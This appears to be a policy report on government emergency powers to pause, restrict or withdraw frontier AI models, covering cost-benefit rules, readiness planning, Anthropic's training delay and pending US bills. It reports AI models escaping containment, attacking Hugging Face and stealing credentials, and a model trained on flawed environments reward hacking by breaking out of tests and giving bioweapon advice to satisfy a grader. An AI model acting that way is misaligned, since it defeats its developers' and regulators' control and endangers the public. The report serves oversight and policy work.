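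Suppose that acting costs 2 and the possible loss is 100. If delaying a release would avert 80 per cent of the loss, then by the earlier break-even rule the delay is worthwhile when the chance of danger exceeds 2.5 per cent. If removing the download page a week after release would avert only 2 per cent, the break-even chance is 100 per cent, so the government would gain nothing even if it were certain of the danger. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a government should be more cautious when testing an open model before release than when testing a hosted one.

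Before shutting down a hosted model, officials should also check whether anyone can already download a model with the same dangerous ability. If so, they should put more effort into defence.

A model spreading by itself across computers in many countries would be even harder to deal with. In a 2025 paper for RAND, an American research institute, Michael Vermeer concluded that the technical tools for countering one were unlikely to be reliable. For example, a specialised AI sent to hunt it down might itself get out of control. Vermeer also thought that a country acting alone at short notice would probably do too little and might make matters worse.

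### What makes an option ready

An official can use an option within hours only if somebody has already prepared the details. In the June episode, the Commerce Department took two weeks to arrive at an order restricting a hosted model to approved organisations. A plan for such an order should name the post that decides and a deputy for nights and holidays. Mengesha and colleagues recommend choosing a lead institution in advance for each kind of crisis. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposed CAISI as the lead agency for AI risks. But CAISI tests models and cannot order a company to withdraw one, so the plan would also have to name an official who can.

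Lawyers should then draft the order, leaving blanks for the model and the date. It might read:

> From 6 p.m. today the developer may provide the model named above only to the organisations in Annex A and their staff, whatever their nationality. This order ends in 14 days unless the named official renews it in writing. The official will lift it sooner if the reported jailbreak succeeds fewer than ten times in 1,000 attempts by the AI security institute on the repaired model.

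The nationality clause avoids the problem that made Fable 5 unavailable to every user in June. The test requires the jailbreak to succeed less than 1 per cent of the time, a standard Anthropic's new classifier met against Amazon's technique. However, a model could pass while a slightly different jailbreak still worked, so the institute should also test variations.

The expiry date prevents the restriction from continuing merely because nobody has ended it. An expiry date would be dangerous in an order about an escaped model, because the order might lapse while copies were still running. Such an order should last until the institute confirms that the threat is gone, and the official should have to explain in writing every two weeks why it is still necessary.

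Governments also need to test their contacts. Officials should have a number for the person at each major developer and cloud company who can switch a model off, and should ring it from time to time, including at night. A contact list takes little effort to compile, but it will soon be out of date if nobody uses it. Mengesha and colleagues note that governments built their response networks during the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry attack and COVID-19 rather than beforehand.

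Plans for cyberattacks need the same maintenance. *Planning for Significant Cyber Incidents* (Kotila, Hodgson and colleagues, 2022) advises agencies to distribute an approved plan, practise it, record what they learn and keep it up to date. Another RAND study, *Managing Response to Significant Cyber Incidents* (Hodgson, Clark-Ginsberg and colleagues, 2022), suggests that governments and companies agree on how to decide whether an incident is serious enough to activate a joint plan. Without that agreement, a company might still be investigating while the government waits for the joint response to start.

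### Choosing what to prepare first

Keeping every option ready for every kind of danger would take more staff than most governments are likely to provide. They usually choose which dangers to prepare for by ranking risks by likelihood and impact. Britain's national risk assessment, for example, leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and those with an estimated likelihood below once in 100,000 years. This approach works poorly for AI because experts disagree widely about what will happen and when.

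Mengesha and colleagues tried another method in a pilot published in August 2026. They asked what a government would need to be able to do in many different crises and looked for abilities that would be useful in most of them, without estimating how likely each crisis was.

#### How the pilot worked

The researchers chose four kinds of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, biological weapons and cyberattacks. For each, they picked three yes-or-no questions and looked for a scenario to fit every combination of answers, which gives up to eight scenarios. For cyberattacks, the questions were:

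- Did somebody intend the outcome?
- Do only a few people or organisations have the capability?
- Did the AI take the decisive action without human approval?

For loss of control, the paper considers whether access is concentrated, whether the harm is tangible and whether AI has already begun to improve itself. When several scenarios fit the same answers, it uses the most severe one. A full set would have 32 scenarios, but the paper gives the total as 28 in one place and 29 in another.

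Choosing scenarios this way makes it harder to fill the list with whatever worries officials most at the time. Twelve of the 15 scenarios that the US government once used for national planning involved terrorism, which skewed the list of abilities it prepared. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that the new method still depends on which questions are chosen, but other people can see which ones were.

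The researchers then listed 65 abilities a government might need, each combining an action with a target, such as containing a model that people are already using. For each scenario, raters first answered three yes-or-no questions, which the paper calls gates: whether the scenario creates a need for the ability, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They then scored the ability's effectiveness and its harmful side effects on separate three-point scales. Separate scores matter because an ability can be both very effective and very damaging, which an average would hide.

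A government can apply different decision rules to the same ratings, depending on what it cares about most.

| Decision rule | When an ability counts in a scenario |
|---|---|
| **No-regret** | The scenario needs it, it is at least partly effective, and its side effects are not severe |
| **Decisive-only** | It changes the course of the crisis, and its side effects are not severe |
| **Do-no-harm** | It is at least partly effective and costs only money and effort |
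| **Load-bearing** | It is at least partly effective and has no substitute |
| **Worst-case** | It passes the load-bearing rule in a scenario that threatens human survival |

Suppose a model is helping someone design a pathogen that could cause a global catastrophe, though not human extinction. Raters judge that cutting off the model would change the course of the crisis, that no other response would be enough, and that other users would suffer significant but not severe harm. The ability to cut off the model then counts under the no-regret, decisive-only and load-bearing rules, but not under the other two. An ability's final score under each rule is the share of scenarios in which it counts.

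#### What it found

Mobilising institutions and taking joint action with other countries ranked at or near the top under most of the rules. If that result holds, a government could begin with these two before deciding how much risk it will accept. Both are also fairly cheap to prepare.

Under the decisive-only rule, by contrast, mobilising institutions changed the course of the crisis in only 4 per cent of scenarios. Containing a deployed model did so in 32 per cent, the highest figure for any option. Coordination is therefore useful in almost all scenarios but rarely enough on its own. A government that prepared only its meetings and telephone lists could bring the right people together quickly, but they would have few measures ready to carry out.

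The raters thought a government would usually have to prepare 12 of the 13 abilities they assessed, because it could not improvise them in time. The problem was worst for loss of control, where up to 12 of the 13 were indispensable in a single scenario. For biological and cyber threats, existing agencies could improvise more of the response.

These results are very provisional. Mengesha and colleagues rated only 13 of the 65 abilities, each at most twice, and did the rating themselves. Some of the other 52 might rank higher. One of their conventions may also favour coordination. They assumed that whatever an ability leads to was already in place, so they judged mobilising institutions as if those institutions could then act effectively, which they might not be able to do in a real crisis.

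The pilot also doesn't cover triggers, and it identifies what a government would need without assessing what any particular government has. A country could use it to decide which orders to draft first, but would still have to decide when to use them. Even so, the method is better than preparing for the most recent incident, and a government could repeat it with outside experts and the full list at modest cost.

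### Earlier plans for AI emergencies

The best-known alternative is to plan for one danger in detail. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) did this for RAND in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*. They found no clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and no agreement on which warning signs matter most. They recommended that governments and developers agree on a shared definition. They also recommended that governments consider mandatory reporting and track computing resources, and that developers prepare fast, flexible containment and practise their escalation procedures.

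RAND published the report in July 2025, a year before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. In it, Somani and colleagues warned that containment might fail if an AI system gained control of significant resources before anyone noticed. OpenAI's models did take passwords and keys before the company discovered the escape, though on a much smaller scale than in the report's scenario. The report is more useful for deciding what to build than for deciding what to do during an incident, since governments still have to work out the individual orders.

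Wasil and colleagues took a broader approach in 2024, with three scenarios: an AI system escapes control after speeding up AI research, a foreign actor steals model weights, and users get round a public model's safeguards to develop a biological weapon. Mengesha and colleagues nevertheless describe this work as covering a single class of threat. In the escape scenario, worried employees at the developer could have warned the government, but did not know whom to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously.

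Several of the ten recommendations would fill that gap, including regular government interviews with developers' staff, a hotline answered by people trained to recognise an AI emergency, and government auditors working inside the companies, like the resident inspectors at nuclear plants. Two years later, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and called for a law requiring them. OpenAI has also invited outside groups in. But the companies made these arrangements voluntarily, whereas Wasil and colleagues wanted the government to place the auditors.

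### Anthropic's six-week delay

Amodei's essay also announced a delay in training, which offers a rare chance to estimate the effect of one of the more disruptive options. Anthropic had put off its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as its developers intend. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, no incident had prompted the decision, and Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reported that the company moved more than 100 technical staff from work on stronger models to safety-related projects.

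Anthropic will also try a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. This is meant to slow a process in which each AI model helps build a stronger one. Amodei suggested that the law should require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled both measures. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland's (2026) median estimate is that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate how long waiting periods would postpone superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

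| Measure | Estimated postponement | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining, once | Dangerous capabilities: 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research: about 2 weeks; automation of nearly all white-collar work: about 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence: 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research: about 2 months; automation of nearly all white-collar work: 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
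| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence: 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

The six-week delay gains only about two to three days, or 5 to 7 per cent of its length, because Anthropic's researchers can keep developing better methods in the meantime and use them when pretraining begins. A waiting period has a larger total effect because it applies to each new model. But researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse, so even a 60-day wait gains far less than the year or two that Amodei had hoped pacing might provide.

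The two sets of estimates are not independent evidence, because Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model. Lifland also stresses that the uncertainty is wide. A forecast of how fast AI will speed up its own development could easily be wrong by more than the few days at issue. The estimates support the conclusion that delaying one stage of training would slow AI development only a little better than they support any exact number of days.

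Critics wanted much more than the 14-day wait. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called it hopelessly inadequate and argued for stopping. Lifland wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown with China, and to resume slowly if China refuses. Amodei considers a full stop neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland and Amodei differ on this because they disagree about how long safety research will take. Lifland expects it to take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, whereas Amodei believes careful choices can make the risks very small.

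Outsiders also have trouble telling how much Anthropic gave up by pausing. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether the company had just finished a round of pretraining and moved its computers to the next stage of work, as it might have done anyway. Nobody has published evidence that this happened. A government that ordered a pause would need the developer's computing records, or inspectors on site, to find out.

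### What a pause has to be used for

The forecasters measured how long the delay postpones danger, but Anthropic's stated aim was to get safety work done first. Six weeks could be very valuable if the company used them to make its weights much harder to steal, even if the next model arrived only a few days later.

Suppose a model in development has a 5 per cent chance of causing a loss of 100, and each week of pause costs 0.5. If engineers can halve the risk in three weeks, the pause saves 2.5 on average and costs 1.5. If they need six weeks, it costs 3, which is more than it saves. If nobody repairs anything, a three-week pause still costs 1.5 and only delays the risk briefly. These numbers are invented, and the benefit of pausing would be smaller if engineers could do some of the work while training continued.

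Anthropic's earlier pauses suggest which work is worth doing during a pause. Developers train models with reinforcement learning, which rewards success at tasks, but a badly designed task can reward cheating. In April Anthropic stopped all changes to its main set of training tasks for about a month while staff rebuilt the system. They found faults in more than 10 per cent of the task environments and restored these only after repairing them.

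The company later tested how much such faults matter by training a model on 80 flawed environments. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and gave advice on making biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved as much. This is good evidence that repairing the tasks was worthwhile, although it comes from the company's own simulations.

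The work also had a serious gap. Anthropic wrote that its security effort had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outsiders, where the incidents it disclosed in July took place. It later acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment of that severity either. A developer can spend a pause working on the faults it knows about and miss a more serious one, so outside evaluators should help decide what the work covers.

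After those incidents, Anthropic paused only its riskier training environments for several weeks and built a classifier to block escape attempts. It then resumed most of the training but kept some environments closed until a person could review them. A partial pause like this interrupts less work than stopping everything, and it lets the developer restart each part when it is safe instead of restarting everything on a fixed date. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports a similar argument from Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, about OpenAI's two-week pause in August. She argued that pacing means taking enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, not delaying for a set period.

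Others doubted that the companies had used their time well enough. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that they still seemed to lack serious preventive controls, and that the industry needed predictable slowdowns that outsiders could verify. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for such slowdowns. They wrote that society might need time to address new risks, improve security and strengthen oversight, but that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone.

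Governments would also have work to do during a pause. If the warning concerned cyberattacks, they could arrange a second test, send the findings to software makers, and help hospitals and power companies install the fixes. An order to pause should list these tasks alongside the developer's, name a person responsible for each, and set a test that shows when it is finished. For example, to show that the model's weights are secure, the developer might have to hire a team of attackers and demonstrate that they could not reach the weights within a week. If the attackers succeeded, the pause would continue for the systems they had broken into, and training could resume elsewhere.

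## Legal authority to act, and the checks on it

A developer can refuse a government order to pause training or withdraw a model unless a law makes the order binding. As of December 2026, the United States has no law written for that purpose. Officials have export controls, which Congress designed for other problems, and promises from companies. At least seven proposals would give officials more authority, and they differ mainly over how close a disaster must be before the government may act and who can overrule the official who decides.

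### What American officials can do now

Export control is the only federal power that officials have used to take an AI model offline. It comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department restrict exports for national security or foreign policy reasons. The department does not have to show that harm is imminent. A company that disobeys risks a civil penalty of $300,000 (adjusted upward for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A person who wilfully disobeys can go to prison for up to 20 years.

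Congress also exempted most decisions under this Act from the Administrative Procedure Act, which companies normally use to challenge federal agencies in court. A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or exceeds the statute, but those cases are harder to win. The Commerce Department can therefore act quickly and with little oversight, but only on exports. It could not have used this power to stop OpenAI's American staff from running the research model that attacked Hugging Face in July.

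The executive order of 2 June, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security" (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14409*, 2026), gave officials no comparable power. According to OODA Loop's *White House Issues Executive Order Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, its three parts cover the government's own cyber defences, the voluntary framework for new models, and the prosecution of people who use AI for crime. A president can direct federal agencies by executive order, but needs a statute to impose new duties on private companies. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of the House, said that no federal agency "has clear authority to step in when something goes wrong" (quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*).

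The framework may be less voluntary in practice than its name suggests. The Center for American Progress, a think tank that is close to the Democrats and opposes the administration on most things, argues that President Trump has created the equivalent of a licensing system, in which the administration decides what standards a new model must meet, who sees it early and when the public gets it. The events of the summer give this argument some support. OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 at the government's request in June, when every developer had just seen what happened to Anthropic. A company has a strong reason to agree to a voluntary request if it knows officials can send it an export control letter.

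The administration discussed the framework at the White House on 4 August with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others, but has still not published it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller developers were unhappy about the secrecy. They have good reason to be, because the framework covers models that "match or exceed" today's most advanced ones, according to the Center for American Progress, and that threshold rises whenever a leading company releases a better model. A small developer could be covered one month and not the next, even though the danger posed by its model had not changed.

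#### The September accord

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI of every kind.) Reuters reported that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 3 December). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) also reports the December deadline.

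The companies will therefore have to choose their auditors a month before the standards are due. That could be sensible if the auditors help to write the standards, but a company might also prefer a lenient auditor. The accord could give officials better information about what happens inside the six companies, but it does not give them a way to stop a model if that information is alarming. The deadlines are also voluntary, so a company that misses one does not break the law.

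States have stronger rights to information but no greater power to stop a model. California's attorney general can seek civil penalties under SB 53, as Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* explains, but the law does not let the state order a model offline.

### Europe, Britain and China

The European Union has the clearest existing power. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. A panel of independent scientists can send the Commission a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The Commission can then demand documents, test the model itself and ask the developer to reduce the risk. Under Article 93, it may also request that the developer restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide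 annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can ask the EU's Court of Justice to review the fine.

The Act oddly sets a higher standard of proof for safety measures than for withdrawal. Before it asks for safety measures, the Commission must have tested the model and found "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk. For withdrawal, Article 93 requires only that the step be "necessary and appropriate". A cautious Commission would probably want the same evidence for both. The main doubt is about speed. The process involves documents, tests and a dialogue with the developer, which is poorly suited to a warning that leaves officials two days to act. The power also concerns models on the EU market, so a research model that an American company uses only in its own laboratory would probably be out of reach.

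Britain's AISI is one of the best-funded testing institutes, but it needs developers' permission to test their models and cannot stop a release. In an extreme case, ministers could turn to the very broad powers in Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. It lets them make temporary regulations if an emergency has happened or is about to happen, the need is urgent, and existing laws would not be enough. The regulations lapse within seven days of going before Parliament unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case, although ministers can make new ones. Ministers did not use Part 2 even for COVID-19, and a British regulation might have little effect on a model that runs on servers in Virginia.

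China has a general system for emergencies, from floods to epidemics, with four phases: prevention, warning, response and recovery. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), Chinese authorities are extending it to advanced AI but are still developing the prevention and warning phases. The paper proposes using the main elements of a frontier safety framework in those two phases, including tests before release and measures prepared in advance for each level of capability.

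The proposal fits the Chinese system fairly easily, because officials already grade public warnings in four colours, from blue to red, and could tie each colour to a test result. Rules from 2023 already let Chinese regulators order a company to suspend a public AI service, so the proposal would mainly add a trigger for using that power. But the Communist Party controls the courts, so a published threshold would do little to restrain officials who wanted to act before it was met.

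### The proposals in Congress and California

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the first of the seven proposals, the AI Kill Switch Act, on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or limit a model. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) would later decide which companies, models and incidents the law covers. The department would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), published by Lieu's office.

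The same week, Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, put forward the FRONTIER Act, which would give the emergency power to the Commerce Secretary. According to Policy Gradients, a newsletter that favours the bill, it grew out of a nearly 300-page draft called the Great American AI Act.

In September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and would let the government block certain unsafe models. They had not published any text and were still discussing how much power the government would have, according to *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026).

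Politico published Anthropic's own draft bill on 16 October, after the company had shown it to members of Congress in confidence. The bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would have to report such a risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. The developer could pay them, provided the fee did not depend on the result.

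Two more proposals followed in November. On the 18th, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, published recommendations that include authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The governor-elect has said he will work on them with the legislature from January, according to the Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*. The next day two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, 2026) promises "targeted emergency authority" with due process. A draft of the full text followed on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service.

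| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Standard of proof | Court review | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI Kill Switch Act**, July | Emergencies such as a loss of control; CISA to define | Homeland Security | Not reported | Not reported | Up to $20 million a day for defying an order; up to $2 million a day for having no kill switch |
| **FRONTIER Act**, July text | Imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce Secretary | A preliminary determination, then a written finding | After the order, in federal court | Up to $10 million per violation per day; criminal if wilful |
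| **Senate draft**, September | A model judged unsafe | Not settled | Not reported | The company may sue in federal court | Not reported |
| **Anthropic's draft**, October | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | Commerce Department, with a court | The government must show a court the risk | Before the model is blocked | Not reported |
| **SAFE AI Act**, November and December | A "serious and immediate danger" | Commerce Secretary | Not reported | "Due process" | Civil penalties |
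| **California**, November | An emergency | The state | Undefined | Not reported | Not reported |

The seventh proposal, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues call this a full licensing system and see it as a formal version of what the administration already does.

#### How the FRONTIER Act would work

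The FRONTIER Act's emergency section sets out the fullest procedure. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model. An order would go through these steps:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and gives the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless there is no time.
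2. A provisional order takes effect and expires after 45 days.
3. A final order requires a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. It expires after 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only on a fresh finding.
4. Each order states its basis, its restrictions and the conditions for ending it. Once the developer meets those conditions or the risk has passed, the Secretary must lift the order.
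5. The developer can ask for a quick hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to the federal district court in Washington.

Congress would receive every order, and a report twice a year on how the Secretary had used the power.

Under these rules, Anthropic would have received the government's reasons in writing during the June episode and known what it had to repair. One part of the bill's definition of catastrophic risk covers help with a weapon that is "not otherwise publicly available", so Anthropic's finding that weaker models could produce the same exploit would have been central to the hearing, and the Secretary might well have lost.

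But the bill would not have prevented the June order. It would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Lutnick cited a different reason, the danger that foreign military intelligence services would use the models, and he could cite it again. To cover such orders, Congress would have to apply the bill's time limits and hearings to export controls on AI models.

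In July the Secretary could have restricted OpenAI's internal research model, which no export control could fully do, but would have had difficulty finding out about it. Under the July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (Rep. Lori Trahan's office, 2026), each of the largest developers must hire a licensed evaluator, who must tell the Secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk. This duty starts, at the earliest, a year after the government licenses the first evaluator able to take a client, and the licensing rules are not due until 180 days after the bill becomes law. The SAFE AI Act has a similar gap. The Secretary would get the power to halt models almost at once, but most of the bill's other measures would take 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem. For the first year or more, a Secretary could therefore have the power to stop a model but very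 few of the people meant to say when to use it.

The provisions for the office that would run this system are also thin. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the July text establishes the office's head, an Under Secretary for AI Security, in a single line among the definitions. According to Bureau of AI, the revised bill adds an Office of AI Security, guaranteed access for evaluators inside the companies, and penalties connected with near misses.

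### Must the danger be imminent?

Most of the proposals let officials act only when a danger is close, which many safety advocates think is too late. In a letter to the Senate on 16 September, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), organisations including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute asked for mandatory independent audits and binding safety standards set by the government. They argued that companies had not been fully open about models escaping control, and that voluntary transparency reveals only what companies choose to disclose.

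A standard based on imminence works poorly when a danger is constant. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that criminals will use a certain model to cause a catastrophe within a year, with the risk spread evenly. The chance in any one month is about 1.8 per cent. If the catastrophe would cause a loss of 100, suspending the model for a month prevents a loss of 1.8 on average, so the suspension is worth ordering if it causes a loss of only 1. But an official who has to show that the catastrophe is about to happen will fail, because there is a 98 per cent chance that nothing will happen that month. The official will fail every month, although the chance of a catastrophe within three years is almost one in two.

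These numbers are invented, and supporters of an imminence requirement worry about what happens if such estimates are wrong. If the yearly chance is 1 per cent instead of 20, a month's suspension saves less than 0.1 and is a serious mistake. Nobody can establish which figure is right, so a Secretary who may act on an estimate alone could justify suspending almost any advanced model. Under an imminence requirement, the Secretary must point to something specific, such as a planned attack or a model that has already escaped.

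The word "imminent" may be weaker than it looks. The summary of the FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as one that is foreseeable and material. Read literally, this requires the *risk* to be present, but the harm could be a year away, so the model in the example would qualify. A judge might well reject that reading and give "imminent" its ordinary meaning, so Congress should say which meaning it intends before a Secretary has to apply the term.

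Anthropic's draft received the harshest criticism on this point. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*, the draft would in effect make the Commerce Department the only agency that could stop such a model. An Anthropic spokesperson called the company's proposals "sensible policies", but the company later said it would rewrite the clause on state laws because the wording was "not precise enough", as The Next Web reported in October.

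The two bills' triggers use the same figures for deaths and damage, so the difference in strength comes mainly from when the government must justify its action. The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary stop the model first and defend the decision afterwards, whereas Anthropic's proposal would require the government to persuade a court first. In the earlier break-even example, a response on day 1 averted 72 per cent of the loss and one on day 5 averted 49 per cent, so four days of legal argument would lose about a third of the benefit. Federal judges could shorten the delay by issuing temporary orders within a day, but it is hard to see how a judge with no technical staff would assess a jailbreak overnight.

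#### Acting earlier without an emergency

A government can also avoid arguing over whether a danger is imminent by setting conditions for release. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators inside the companies would test each model before anyone used it, and the Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The bill would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain capability and require a minimum level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues believe this would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research.

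The developer then has to satisfy the evaluators before release, so the state does not have to prove an emergency afterwards. But such a system depends heavily on the people who run it. In June, OpenAI proposed a milder version, in which a CAISI evaluation would be compulsory but could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that such a gate is only as strong as CAISI's capacity. If developers instead had to wait for CAISI to finish, a small and overworked institute would hold up every release, including harmless ones.

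A power to investigate is a better first step than either. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary require an extra assessment of one of the largest developers at any time, to repeat a finding or to follow a significant change in risk. The Under Secretary would not have to show that a catastrophe was close. After the employees' warnings in November, an official with this power could have sent evaluators into Anthropic and OpenAI within days. The investigation would have taken staff time and risked exposing some trade secrets, but no customer would have lost access to a model.

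### The fear of abuse

Every federal proposal that names a decision-maker gives the decision to a member of the president's cabinet, who answers to voters at least indirectly but also has political allies and enemies. The Center for American Progress cites Trump's record of retaliation against opponents as a reason to fear his control over releases. The June order applied to a company that had been fighting the administration for months over military uses of Claude. This does not prove that the order was retaliation, and Amazon's report gave officials a real reason to worry, but the public had no way to find out which motive mattered more.

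None of the proposals provides a fully independent check on the official who gives the order. Under the FRONTIER Act's July text, the Secretary gives the order and also appoints the Under Secretary, who heads the office that examines the evidence. The Kill Switch Act requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to consult two other officials, but they have no veto, and all three work for the same president.

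Developers of open models have a separate reason to worry, because the Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their most advanced models. A developer can't do this once it has published a model's weights. Unless CISA writes an exception, the requirement could amount to a ban on publishing the weights of any model it covers. Some safety advocates would welcome such a ban, but Congress should decide openly whether to impose one and not leave it to an agency's rules on emergency switches.

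Finally, a mistaken order can do lasting commercial harm. Customers who lose a model for six weeks will probably move to a competitor, and many will stay there. A fine for disobeying an order has to outweigh that loss. If a company had defied a shutdown order for the 18 days that the June controls lasted, it would have owed up to $360 million under the Kill Switch Act, or up to $180 million for a single violation under the FRONTIER Act. The richest developers might accept a fine of that size to keep a successful product on sale, but the threat of criminal charges is harder to treat as a business cost.

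### Do expiry dates, review and published reasons help?

An expiry date limits the harm a mistaken order can do, which is useful to both sides. Suppose a suspension does 0.1 units of harm a day and would avert 60 units if the danger is real. A 45-day order does 4.5 units of harm, so it is worth giving if the chance of danger exceeds 7.5 per cent. A 14-day order does 1.4 units, which lowers the threshold to about 2.3 per cent. People who want early action could therefore gain from accepting short orders, which are reasonable on weaker evidence. This works only if testers can reach an answer in two weeks. Otherwise, the Secretary will have to renew the order or let a possibly dangerous model return.

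By this measure, the FRONTIER Act allows orders to last too long. A provisional order would require only a preliminary determination, yet it could last two and a half times as long as the June controls did. A final order could follow, so a company might lose its product for 135 days before the Secretary had to make a fresh finding. It would be better to limit a first order to 14 days unless a model has escaped, and to allow longer orders once a second team has confirmed the danger.

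Review after the fact suits emergencies because it does not slow the first order. Officials who know that a judge will later ask for the evidence should be less willing to act on a rumour. It protects the company less well, because judges tend to defer to the government on national security, and a victory after two months will not bring back lost customers. A developer that needs the same department's goodwill for its next release may also decide not to sue.

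A company can challenge an order in court, but nobody can easily challenge a Secretary who receives a warning and does nothing, which is another limit of court review that the debate has mostly overlooked. Nearly all the checks in the FRONTIER Act guard against false alarms. When an evaluator reports an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary only has to consider it. Officials may well be under more pressure to wait than to act, as were the bank regulators who watched failing banks for almost two years. Congress could correct this with a small change, by requiring the Secretary to answer every such report in writing within, say, 48 hours and to send the answer to the relevant committees.

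State powers offer a second protection against missed warnings. If California could also stop a model, a developer would have to convince two governments that the model was safe. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that the federal government had opposed state efforts to regulate frontier AI. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would also have blocked new state rules on reporting, audits and transparency. The revised FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act all leave stronger state laws in place, a change that Hashim and colleagues find remarkable. The drawback of state powers is that a developer might face two shutdown orders with different conditions for ending them.

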